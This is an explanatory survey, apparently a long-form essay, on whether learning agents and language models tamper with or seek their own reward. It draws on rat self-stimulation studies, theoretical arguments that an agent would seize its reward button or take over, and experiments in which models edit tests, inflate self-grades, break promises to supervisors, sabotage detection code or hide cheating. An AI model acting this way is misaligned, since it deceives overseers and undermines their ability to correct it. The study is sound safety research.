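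A rat also has other things to do, and which reward it seems to prefer depends on the test. When each dose requires twice as many presses as the last, rats press more for cocaine than for saccharin, an artificial sweetener. But when Serge Ahmed's laboratory offered the same rats a choice between the two, most took the saccharin. Redish suggests that repeated pressing relies on habit and the choice relies on planning, and that the two systems value cocaine differently. The robot has only one set of estimates, so a high rate of bumping does show that it values bumping above its alternatives, but a rat's high rate of pressing is not safe evidence of the same preference.

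Pain works as a built-in penalty for animals, and a mild shock made about half the mice cut back. The robot has no such penalty, so even if every bump dents its head, the dents don't affect its learning until the button breaks or the designer adds a penalty for damage. Self-preservation is therefore a poor safeguard in a machine, and it didn't reliably protect the rats that went hungry or the woman with the thalamic electrode either.

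Whether the robot will press doesn't depend on whether it feels anything, because error and pleasure are separate in the model. Redish gives the example of a soda machine that delivers exactly what you paid for. You enjoy the drink, but there is no error because you have nothing to learn about the machine. Conversely, a forced error could strengthen an action that brings no enjoyment, as some of Heath's patients seem to have experienced. The comparison between rat and robot therefore doesn't depend on pleasure, and constant pressing is not evidence that the robot feels any.

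The remaining difference is whether the reward signal only trains the learner or is also something the learner seeks. Dopamine clearly trains animals. A natural reward raises the firing of dopamine neurons for only about a fifth of a second, and *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward* (Kim, Baratta and colleagues, 2012) reports that imitating this burst with light is enough to reinforce an action in mice. But Olds's rats ran to the pedal before they had received any current that day, which looks like seeking. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) argue that how strongly a cue attracts an animal depends on the brain's current state as well as on past learning, so the animal's wanting can change before it has learned anything new.

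A program uses the robot's reward to update its estimates, and the robot chooses actions from those estimates alone. If someone switches off the learning and disconnects the button, the robot will keep bumping the shelf exactly as before, whereas one of Olds's rats gave up after about seven unrewarded presses. The rat experiments therefore support the claim that a learner can acquire the habit of triggering its own reward. They are much weaker evidence that a machine would make reward its goal, because that depends on whether training produces an agent that represents its reward and plans to get it. Majha and colleagues' agents represent their reward and plan to get it only because their designers built them that way.

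## Would an agent that understood its reward button try to seize it?

A robot that understood its reward button could work out in advance, rather than discover by accident, that the shelf's edge would push the button down, that each press would produce a reward, and that a trainer who saw this would move the shelf. It could use this knowledge to press the button on purpose and keep the trainer away from the button, or to avoid low shelves. Which it would do depends on what it wants, meaning the outcomes it chooses its plans to achieve. Researchers disagree about what training on reward makes an agent want.

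### Two paths to one number

According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward the agent observes. They look for such goals by drawing a causal influence diagram, in which squares stand for the agent's actions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. An arrow means one thing can influence another. An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its actions to one of its rewards.

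Suppose the agent takes action A_1. The world is then in state S_2, the reward function has settings Θ_2, and the agent receives reward R_2. If the agent can change the settings, the diagram contains two paths:

A_1 → S_2 → R_2

A_1 → Θ_2 → R_2

The agent can get reward by changing the world, for example by delivering a block (the upper path), or by changing how the world is scored (the lower path). The designer wants the block and rarely cares about the scoring settings for their own sake, but a standard learner's objective assigns both paths the same value because they produce the same reward.

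A diagram like this can rule out an instrumental goal but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow only means that an influence is possible. For example, if the trainer held the button down all day, the robot would gain nothing by pressing it too. Everitt and colleagues therefore claim only that a standard agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function.

They also define a reinforcement learning agent as any agent that optimises its cumulative reward. Their analysis shows which actions would increase such an agent's reward, but not that rewarding a robot for blocks produces such an agent. The definition of an instrumental goal does not require the agent to understand anything. They expect these goals to matter mainly in systems capable enough to act on them, and leave open whether acting on them requires advanced causal reasoning.

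### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) studied agents built to pursue reward. They started from AIXI, an idealised planner with unlimited computing power, and gave it a *delusion box*. The box sits between the world and the agent's senses and runs whatever program the agent chooses. At first it passes everything through unchanged. Reward, a number between 0 and 1, passes through the box with the agent's other observations, so the agent can program the box to give it a reward of 1 at every step.

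An agent that is still learning about its world can't be sure that it has such a box. Suppose it thinks there is a box with probability p, and expects an average reward of r̄ if there is one and it leaves it alone. Using the box is then worth at least p, since the reward is 1 if the box exists. Leaving it alone is worth at most

p × r̄ + (1 − p) × 1

The agent will therefore start using the box by the time p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If ordinary work brings an average reward of 0.5, that threshold is about 0.67. If it brings 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91, because the agent has less to gain from the box. These thresholds are upper limits because the calculation assumes that, if there were no box, the agent would get nothing for trying to use one and full reward for working.

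Removing the reward signal does not necessarily help. Ring and Orseau concluded that an agent whose goal is defined by what it observes would program the box to show it the goal being reached. An agent that wants to predict its observations correctly would make the box show something predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would avoid using the box constantly, since it learns nothing about the world from pictures it has made itself. But seeking knowledge can lead to the noisy television problem. In *AIXIjs*, two of the three knowledge-seeking agents became fixated on noise and stopped exploring.

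Ring and Orseau then let the world rewrite the agent's code. In the simplified case they analyse, the only possible replacement is a program that always sets the box's output to zero. The original agent gets full reward for exactly as long as its code stays intact, so its best policy is that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. A robot in this position would no longer care about blocks, but it would care a great deal about who came near it. Ring and Orseau present most of these results as arguments rather than rigorous proofs.

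The reward-seeking agent is also well placed to defend itself, because it falsifies only the reward and still receives accurate information about everything else. Ring and Orseau contrast it with a human drug user, who loses some ability to reason.

AIXIjs includes a small working example. An agent searches a grid for a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile, coloured blue, lets the agent modify itself so that every later observation carries the maximum reward. The agent, which plans six steps ahead, explored normally until the blue tile came within six steps, then gave up the search and went straight to it. After that it did nothing useful, because every action was equally rewarding.

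The agent headed for the blue tile as soon as it could plan that far ahead, without first having to reach the tile by accident. Its aim had not changed, since its program had always scored plans by predicted reward. Like the grid worlds that Majha and colleagues built, this demonstration confirms what a planner does when its designer makes reward the goal.

### The block or the button

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent that starts out unsure what its reward represents would still end up trying to control the signal. When people send a large reward to show that they are satisfied, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that".

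Michael Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. He imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen: its reward equals the number on the box, or it equals the number that reaches the camera. The fetching robot has the same problem. If it has delivered 500 blocks and received 500 rewards, its whole history fits both the hypothesis that it is rewarded for blocks and the hypothesis that it is rewarded when the button goes down.

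The argument has six premises.

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it sees the value of finding out which hypothesis is right.
3. It does not start with a very strong bias towards the hypothesis its designers prefer.
4. A test costs it little compared with the reward at stake.
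5. Some of the actions open to it would give it lasting control over its reward.
6. It can outplay people who try to stop it, if winning is possible at all.

Given the first four premises, the agent would test what its reward depends on. It could hold a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward would follow the paper, which would refute the hypothesis about the box. From then on the agent would plan to control the number the camera sees, because the remaining hypothesis is that this number determines its reward. The robot could run a similar test by pressing its button without having brought a block.

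The other two premises make this dangerous to people. An agent that only taped a 1 over the lens would soon lose its reward, because somebody would remove the tape or switch the agent off. Cohen argues that the best plan for long-term reward is therefore to take control so thoroughly that nobody can interfere. The agent would also have no reason to stop acquiring resources, since more of them could always make its future reward slightly more certain, and nothing in its objective penalizes using energy.

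One of the interviewers suggested showing the agent some papered-over numbers during training and marking them as mistakes. Cohen replied that the agent could still believe that reward is whatever the camera sees, except when the "mistake" signal is on. Enough exceptions might make that hypothesis too complicated for the agent to consider likely, and Cohen would like someone to study this.

Cohen names several cases where the premises fail. The third fails for an agent that plays only chess, because it would find "I am rewarded for winning" far simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that evaluates chess games, and so would never test which is right. The fourth fails for an agent that cares only about its next five rewards, because a test would use up much of that time. Cohen has also designed an agent that violates the second, but thinks ordinary progress in reinforcement learning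 would produce agents that satisfy it.

The third premise is more likely to hold for a household robot, which needs a detailed model of cameras, buttons and people to do its work. Such a robot already represents everything involved in the button hypothesis, so it could consider that hypothesis without adding much to its model. Cohen makes the same point about any agent whose tasks require it to understand computers and cameras.

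Such a robot already represents everything involved in the button hypothesis, so it could consider that hypothesis with little extra complexity. Cohen makes the same point about any agent whose tasks require it to understand computers and cameras.

### Reward that trains without becoming a goal

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, rejects the idea that a trained agent will pursue reward. Turner writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", meaning that it strengthens whatever computations lead to rewarded actions. Those computations need not represent reward.

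In Turner's example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot works, its network is processing information about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens rules such as "if there is rubbish ahead, grab it". Later the robot learns that the button exists and what it does. It can then predict that pressing the button would make it press the button more often in future. Turner asks why it would want that, when nothing in its training has strengthened a rule for seeking presses.

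Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for getting reward, so selection alone doesn't show that an agent will seek reward. If the robot is rewarded only in a room with blue walls, training selects equally for getting reward, binning rubbish and being near blue walls. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people do not make that their goal.

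Cohen accepts the example of evolution but doubts that it will hold for machines. Evolution is slow and works only on situations that have actually occurred, and it has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks. A learning algorithm with a model of the world could train a policy on imagined situations, including ones where the usual route no longer leads to reward or where reward can be had without it.

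Turner's claim has limits, most of which he states in the essay. A 2023 note restricts it to model-free policy gradient methods, which do not plan with a model of the world. These include PPO, the algorithm used in Metoyer's puzzles. Metoyer's agents support the claim a little, since they ended training with less than half the available reward, but they also didn't learn the task. Turner agrees that AIXI would seize its reward, but considers this irrelevant to real systems. According to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern Branwen has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

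Turner also makes an exception for an agent that hits the button early in training while exploring. Credit assignment would then make it more likely to hit the button again, so Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can predict what pressing it would do. The robot at the shelf is such a case. It already meets Turner's definition of a "reward optimizer", which is an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward, whether or not it represents reward.

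Human behavior doesn't clearly support either side. Turner thinks that most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza if they had to choose between that and the pizza itself, and that some people value reward for its own sake. Turner therefore expects advanced agents to care about reward somewhat, but not mainly.

Turner's argument undercuts the first of Cohen's premises, at least as Cohen uses it. An agent could form an excellent hypothesis about where its reward comes from without wanting more of it. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen answers with the example of an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, the agent must learn what each game rewards, so it must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. It could then interfere with that observation.

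This answer works best for agents that must learn new goals from reward while in use. A robot that only fetches blocks doesn't need to, and Cohen concedes that narrow tasks may not require this kind of reasoning. Even the game player might treat the score as a sign of good play and not want to tamper with it, just as a doctor doesn't want to tamper with a thermometer. Cohen would describe such an agent as having an enormous bias towards the hypothesis that reward comes from playing well. In Cohen's view, an agent that "just wants to win" is the same as an agent convinced that reward comes from winning. If so, much of the dispute with Turner is about the third premise, specifically whether ordinary training instils that bias or designers have to arrange it.

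### Refusing the drug

Turner's second argument applies to agents that do look ahead. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish can predict that pressing the button would gradually turn it into a robot that cares about pressing. It would then clear less rubbish, so pressing is a bad idea by its present values.

Hibbard (2013) had already made this argument in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, with methamphetamine as the example. Hibbard's model of the world predicts that addiction would destroy the wish to stay healthy and be close to family. Because Hibbard cares about health and family now, the prediction is a reason not to take the drug, however good it might feel.

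Hibbard does not dispute Ring and Orseau's result for agents that maximise a reward signal, and calls the delusion box a precise analogy to the rat's lever. Hibbard proposes a different kind of agent, which uses its own model to score the state of the world instead of scoring what it observes. A fake picture of a delivered block is worth nothing to such an agent, because in its model the block is still on the floor.

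Everitt and colleagues note that Hibbard showed this only in specific cases. Hibbard acknowledges that the agent also needs an accurate model, although an agent with a bad model would have simpler problems. Hibbard's example is someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

Many people refuse addictive drugs for Hibbard's reason, but others foresee the harm and take them anyway. The woman with the thalamic electrode could not keep to the limits she had asked for. Her foresight protected her only when she acted on it. An agent that chooses partly by habit could also foresee the harm of pressing its reward button and still press it.

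An agent with no wish to press the button may still have a reason to seize it. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarks in it that an AI would probably want control over the button to prevent unwelcome changes to its values. If the robot wants blocks and the trainer plans to start rewarding it for folding laundry, each press could change what the robot wants, so it has a reason to take the button away.

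### Wanting the press

Steven Byrnes takes a position between these two. *Reward button alignment* describes a future AI with a reward button on the wall. The AI learns and plans somewhat as a brain does, and it learns to estimate how good each situation is. Byrnes argues that a few presses would make the AI want the button pressed, as a few doses can make a person want a drug.

The AI has to experience the reward, because that is what updates its estimates, so telling it about the button would not be enough. It also has to see the press, for example on a video feed. The press is then a noticeable event right before every reward, so credit assignment easily attributes the reward to it. Byrnes adds that any other sources of reward, such as curiosity, must be weaker than the button.

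A few presses could be enough to make the AI seek more, because it would only have to learn that they are worth having. It could figure out how to get them from what it already knows about the world. Byrnes points out that a person who has eaten one delicious meal at a restaurant can book a table and work out which buses to take to get back there.

A reader objected that human addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, or to find a better one, so an intelligent AI might not keep wanting the same button. Byrnes replied that people want to quit because other drives compete with the drug, and that the designers in this scenario would have removed those drives. If the AI also came to want other red buttons pressed, it would find that they brought no reward.

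On this account the AI wants the button to be pressed, which is an event in the world, and may not care about the number that the press produces. Even so, it has a reason to take the button from the trainer. It can earn presses, but the trainer might forget, die or raise the standard, and controlling the button removes that risk. Byrnes expects a sufficiently capable AI to seize the button, though he is unsure what it would do next. It might force people to press the button, build a robot to press it or build more buttons. The table applies the same reasoning to the fetching robot, assuming that the robot can plan.

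| What the robot wants | Would it press the button itself? | Why it might take control of the button |
|---|---|---|
| A high reward signal | Yes, unless it can reach the wire behind the button | To stop anyone cutting off the signal |
| The button to go down | Yes | To stop anyone removing the button |
| The trainer to press the button | No | To make the trainer press it, by force or deception |
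| Blocks to arrive | No | To stop presses from changing what it wants |

An observer could hardly tell the top two robots apart while the button works, but they would behave differently if someone disconnected it. The robot whose goal is the signal would stop pressing as soon as it found out, while the robot whose goal is to have the button down would keep pressing until further learning changed that goal.

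### Which event gets the credit

The disagreement is about how far the agent looks ahead, whether it ever tries the button, which event it credits for the reward, and whether it keeps learning while in use. An invented example shows how these factors interact.

Suppose the robot can plan, and scores each plan by adding up learned values for three events: a block arriving, the trainer's hand reaching for the button, and the button going down. Because the three always occur together in training and bring a total reward of 1, a simple learning rule that starts every value at 0 and splits each correction equally among them will settle on 1/3 for each event.

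Now the robot sees a shelf. A fetch takes ten steps and includes all three events, so it is worth 0.1 per step. A bump takes two steps and includes only the last event, so it is worth 1/6 per step, or about 0.17. If we ignore discounting, the robot goes to the shelf, even though it has never pressed its own button. It would keep fetching only if the button had received less than a fifth of the credit.

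Byrnes expects a visible button press to get most of the credit for the reward, while Turner expects most of it to go to whatever the robot was attending to as it worked. Neither has measured how the credit is divided, and the split probably depends on what the agent can see. If the trainer hides the button, the agent never sees a press that could get credit. Byrnes suggests that an AI rewarded with a hidden button for good emails would simply find it satisfying to send them, though he would still expect it to seek power.

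Exploration can overturn a favourable split. Suppose the button's value is only 0.1, so the robot fetches blocks as intended. One accidental bump then brings a reward of 1 when the robot predicted 0.1. With the learning rate of 0.5 from the earlier examples, the button's value rises to 0.55, and going to the shelf becomes the better plan. If the robot then experiences both bumps and fetches for long enough, the button's value settles at 1, and the values of the block and the hand add up to 0, since a fetch brings no more reward than a bump. The robot thus reaches the conclusion of Cohen's test without forming any hypotheses.

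Switching off learning before the first bump would keep the button's value at 0.1, so the robot would continue its task. But a robot that had already learned in training to value the button at 1/3 would still head for the shelf.

Whether an agent with foresight would seize its reward button depends on whether it scores the future by the values it has now or by the reward it will receive. Foresight led the agent in AIXIjs to the blue tile, but Hibbard and Turner rely on it to keep an agent away from the button. A robot that valued the button at 0.1 and understood its own learning rule could foresee that one bump would turn it into a robot that neglects blocks, and avoid the shelf.

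A capable agent could probably predict what would happen if it pressed its reward button. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents need world models* that any agent able to handle a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be recovered from its policy. An agent trained without an explicit model may therefore still be able to make plans involving its button. But the theorem doesn't show that the agent would want to press it, since an agent can accurately predict the result of a press without wanting it.

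Turner's essay also sets aside agents that start out as language models. The rubbish robot gets its first rewards before it has any concept of reward, so those rewards can't strengthen thoughts about reward. A language model has already learned about rewards, buttons and wireheading from text before anyone trains it on a reward. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet tried to analyse what difference this makes.

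## Do language models tamper with their own reward?

Language models give too many answers in training for people to score each one, so developers mostly leave the scoring to software. Lambert (2026) says in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* that the score can come from a reward model trained on human comparisons, another language model acting as a judge, or a check that a computer can run. He says there are around a million training environments, and that training on these scores now generally takes more computing power than the earlier stage of learning from text.

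All of these are reward channels, and a model that can run code or edit files can sometimes reach them.

| What delivers the reward | What a high score should mean | How a model could get the score anyway |
|---|---|---|
| A test suite | The program works | Write a program that passes only these tests, or change the tests |
| A grader model | The answer is good | Write whatever the grader overrates |
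| A score file | The attempt went well | Overwrite the file |
| The model's own grade | The model judges its answer to be good | Always give full marks |

Suppose a model writes a sorting program that a test suite then checks. If the program only returns memorised answers to the test cases, the model has exploited a flawed test. If the model edits the test file to make everything pass, it has altered the scoring, which Everitt and colleagues would call reward tampering. A model could do either without pursuing reward as such. To show that it pursues reward, researchers would need evidence that its behaviour depends on what it believes earns reward, so that it would write a different program if it learned that a different one would be rewarded.

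### Marking its own work

Africa and Ting gave two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, direct control of their reward. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic and summarised news articles in one sentence. The researchers scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary.

The experiment compared three conditions. In "Control", the reward was the true score. In "Honest", the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the reward was still the true score. In "Selfgrade", the reward was the grade the model gave itself.

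The best policy in Selfgrade is for the model to always give itself full marks. Full marks earn a reward of 1 every time, while an honest grade earns at most some amount r below 1, because the model makes mistakes. Grading honestly even once therefore reduces its reward by at least 1 − r, with no later gain to make up for it.

During training on summaries, Llama's reward in Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its true score stayed near 0.05. Its true score in Control was about 0.20, so the model wrote worse summaries when it set its own reward. The average grade in Selfgrade exceeded the true score by about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews.

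Even in Honest, where inflated grades earned nothing, the models graded their summaries about 0.55 above the true scores, so control of the reward accounts for only about 0.37 of the 0.92 inflation. On film reviews and arithmetic, where right and wrong are clearer, these models showed almost no inflation or graded themselves too low.

In Selfgrade, Mistral inflated its own grades but still got about 75% of its arithmetic right. A model can give itself full marks without taking time away from the answer, whereas the robot at the shelf has to stop fetching to bump.

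The experiment shows that ordinary training pushes a language model towards a reward it controls. The models may not have worked out how their grades affected their reward, since training would make high grades more common either way. The experiment was also small, with 500 rounds of training per run on 100 examples. Because the rule as written was "reward equals grade", some researchers would say the models gamed a badly chosen reward rather than tampered with it.

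### Exploiting a flawed test

Language models almost certainly exploit flawed tests. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note that developers have reported this behavior in their own recent frontier models, and that some cases have caused real-world incidents.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at a set of research-engineering tasks, but in under 1% of its attempts at a broader set (Von Arx, Chan and Barnes, 2025, *Recent frontier models are reward hacking*). One likely reason for the difference is that o3 could see the whole scoring program in the research-engineering tasks.

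*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites two reports of later models still cheating. In METR's June 2026 evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to find out about tests it was not supposed to see. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

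Outsiders cannot repeat the training of these models, so it is hard to tell what caused the behaviour. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, therefore turned a set of test worlds from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) into text that a language model can play. Each original world has a reward that the agent observes and a hidden score for what the designer really wants. *AI Safety Gridworlds* concedes that this can seem unfair, since the agent "is being evaluated on a performance function it does not observe".

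Four models first played without any training on the worlds. The prompt showed them the grid and the available actions but did not explain the goal, the reward or the safety rules.

In the Absent Supervisor world, taking a shortcut subtracts points from the observed reward only when a supervisor is present, but always subtracts them from the hidden score. GPT-5-mini had an observed reward of 28.1 and a hidden score of 13.4, and the other three models showed similar gaps. But all four preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. They were not taking advantage of the supervisor's absence, so these gaps are weak evidence of gaming.

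In Boat Race, the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and the designer wants it to complete laps. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth over a single arrow tile, even after writing in its reasoning that it had been oscillating. The "thinking" version of Qwen3-235B, which reasons at length before each move, completed laps and had a hidden score of 48.4, compared with −9.1 for the "instruct" version.

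When Çağatan and Zhao told the instruct version to complete laps, its score rose to 22.0. This closed more than half the gap to the thinking version, so much of what looked like gaming was probably confusion about the goal, although Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the unstated goal was not the main problem.

The training experiments are more convincing. Çağatan and Zhao trained four sizes of another model, Qwen2.5, on the observed reward. Before training, all four scored near the minimum and had no such gap between observed reward and hidden score. After training on Boat Race, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had learned to go back and forth over one arrow, which gave them an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0.

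Laps would have earned the trained models an observed reward of about 50, so they did badly even on the reward they were trained on. Metoyer found the same failure in much simpler agents. In Absent Supervisor, however, the shortcut does earn more observed reward. The largest model reached about 40 there, with a hidden score of about 25, though the researchers had to stop its training early in both worlds to save money.

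Çağatan and Zhao blame a lack of exploration. A language model understands the grid well enough to head straight for the nearest reward, so it never tries a lap or learns how much reward it would earn. Prompting the model to explore delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor but did not prevent it. Giving the model a longer memory of its own moves did not help either.

### Altering the scoring

One of the text worlds, Tomato Watering, also tests tampering. The agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but it can use a bucket to make every tomato look watered. GPT-5-mini had an observed reward of 13.3 and a hidden score of 3.4, which Çağatan and Zhao read as a sign that it exploited the bucket. An agent that exploited it fully could have had an observed reward of about 55, so GPT-5-mini was far from doing that. The prompt did not explain the bucket, so the model may have used it by accident some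 of the time. The instruct version of Qwen3 scored 5.0 on both measures. The researchers did not train any model on this world.

In the best-known experiment on reward editing, described in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on a sequence of environments that rewarded increasingly serious kinds of gaming. At the start, the model could earn reward by agreeing with a user's politics, and later by altering a checklist so that unfinished work counted as done. The researchers then put it in an environment it had not trained on, where it could edit the code that computed its reward.

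The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about one in 730. In 7 of those 45, it also changed the tests, which hid the edit. A control model trained only to be helpful never edited its reward in 100,000 attempts. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so the difference is not due to chance. The experiment shows that training on milder forms of gaming can lead a model to tamper with its reward, though it did so rarely and in artificial environments.

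A year later, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reported an experiment with more realistic training at Anthropic. The researchers taught a model about several ways of making tests report success without a working program, then trained it on coding environments that Anthropic had used for its real models and that were known to have these weaknesses. The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour on unrelated tests also got worse. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in about 12% of attempts. The study provides weaker evidence about how often a model would discover such cheats on its own, because the researchers had described them in advance.

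METR's 2025 report includes an example from outside experiments on cheating. When o3 had to make a program run faster, it changed how the time was measured so that the program appeared fast. GenProg did something similar when it deleted the file of correct answers, but it found its trick by blind search, while o3 wrote the code for its trick itself.

Rewarding models for passing tests can also be enough to teach them to alter the tests, if they can access the test files. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models with openly available weights, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks. The training rewarded any solution that passed the tests, however the model got there. According to Højmark and colleagues, both models learned to modify the test files. Redwood set out to produce models that cheat, so the experiment does not show how often normal training produces them.

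The evidence that language models alter their scoring is good, since it comes from several laboratories and from models that nobody had trained to cheat. But it doesn't establish how often models do this in general. In these experiments the model could reach the scoring code, often by design, and nobody has published how often that is true in the roughly one million environments that Lambert describes.

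### Working for the grader

A model that edits its tests might have learned only that editing tests works. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied whether models pursue reward more generally. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that gets high scores without representing the grader doesn't count, so the definition is compatible with Turner's view that reward can train an agent without becoming its goal.

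It is normally hard to test whether a model's goal is to please its grader or to help its user, because both goals lead to the same behavior when the grader rewards helpfulness. Telling the model in a prompt that the grader and user disagree doesn't work well either. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated such a prompt as a test and sided with the user.

The researchers therefore changed what the model believed. They generated thousands of fake memos, news articles and style guides, and trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy read documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how an AI behaved. The measure was then

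gap = (rate of style f when the grader wants f and users do not) − (rate of style f when users want f and the grader does not)

A positive gap means the model's behavior favors the grader. For most comparisons, the researchers converted each rate p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so that a change from 95% to 99% doesn't look negligible next to one from 40% to 60%.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points in one training run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law on coding style. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training. The gaps between the other parties stayed flat or changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not simply become more obedient to anyone the documents mentioned. The gap in favour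 of the grader clearly grew on two of the four main tests, while results on the other two were mixed.

Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model needs a file-editing tool to finish a coding task, but to get access it has to promise a supervisor never to use the tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, these preferences are swapped. The table shows how often each version of the model broke its promise.

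| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise nearly 87% of the time before it had read any documents. Documents describing a grader that favored finishing the task changed this rate little, while documents describing one that favored honesty nearly stopped the lying. Results were similar in a second test, where the model could falsify a company's regulatory reports. These figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released, because that version had safety training.

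Højmark and colleagues also ran their test on Redwood's two cheating models. On short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to modify test files. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 2 points for the original and 15 for the cheating version. The documents never mentioned test files, so the cheating models had apparently learned something broader than modifying them.

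### How far this shows a wish for reward

The method could be picking up something other than reward-seeking. To check, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership, then tested whether the method could tell them apart. It mostly could, but on three of the four tests the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, which the researchers attribute to weak training. The fake documents might also make the grader slightly more persuasive than the user or OpenAI's leadership, although a constant bias would not explain why the gap grew between early and late versions of o3.

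Random variation is unlikely to explain the honesty result. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates fell between 82% and 86%. The repeats shared most of their documents, so the true variation is probably larger, but it would have to be far larger to produce a 78-point gap.

The main weakness is that the trend comes from one training run of one model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. The attempt was a project for a training course, and Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model could mean that the documents had not worked. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that all such training makes models seek reward.

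Even for o3, "reward" means the grader's approval. The definition covers both a model that seeks approval for its own sake and one that seeks it as a means, for example to avoid being retrained, and the test can't distinguish them. In the honesty test, the late version of o3 did what it believed the grader would reward, but it didn't take over the grader. This is more like a robot that works to get its trainer to press the reward button than one that presses the button itself.

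Other evidence comes from what models write while reasoning and from their internal activity. In one transcript that the researchers picked out, a user asks a late version of o3 for an odd number, but the prompt includes a note that the grader rewards even ones. The model decides to give an even number. Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, which Højmark and colleagues summarise, found that the model represents its grader internally even when it doesn't mention one. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model against that representation, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This suggests the model was using what it knew about the grader to earn reward, though not that it valued reward above everything else.

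### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Training can only strengthen what a model already does at least occasionally. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model from Reflection AI, gives a simple rule for how fast a behaviour spreads. If the behaviour occurs in a fraction π of attempts, and those attempts have an average advantage Ā over the others at the same task, each batch of training raises its weight by

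Δθ = κη · π · Ā

where κη is a constant of the training recipe. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, with a gap g between the average scores of the two kinds of attempt, the log-odds L of the behaviour then grow at the rate

dL/dt ≈ 2κηgπ(1 − π)

With the same g, the log-odds of a behaviour found in half of all attempts grow about 25 times as fast as those of a behaviour found in 1% of them, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 and 0.01 × 0.99 is about 0.01. If a model rarely thinks about the grader, that habit would therefore spread slowly at first, even if it always increased the reward.

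*Physics of RL*, an essay with a toy model of training, explores how a habit of reasoning about reward might spread despite a slow start. A language model can get better at a task through attempts that include this reasoning or through attempts that don't. Training in one environment also affects behaviour in others. A trick for one kind of puzzle may be useless elsewhere, but asking what the grader checks could help in every environment, so each one would strengthen the habit a little. In the toy model, the rarer the habit is at the start, the more environments are needed for it to prevail.

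This result holds only if reasoning about reward gives better results on average than working directly on the task, and carries over to new environments at least as well as ordinary skills do. The essay includes a warning against taking the details too seriously. In the comments, one reader objected that the analysis leaves out the effort of reasoning about reward, which may not be worthwhile if the AI still has to learn each task. The reader also pointed out that arithmetic carries over between tasks without being a form of reward-seeking.

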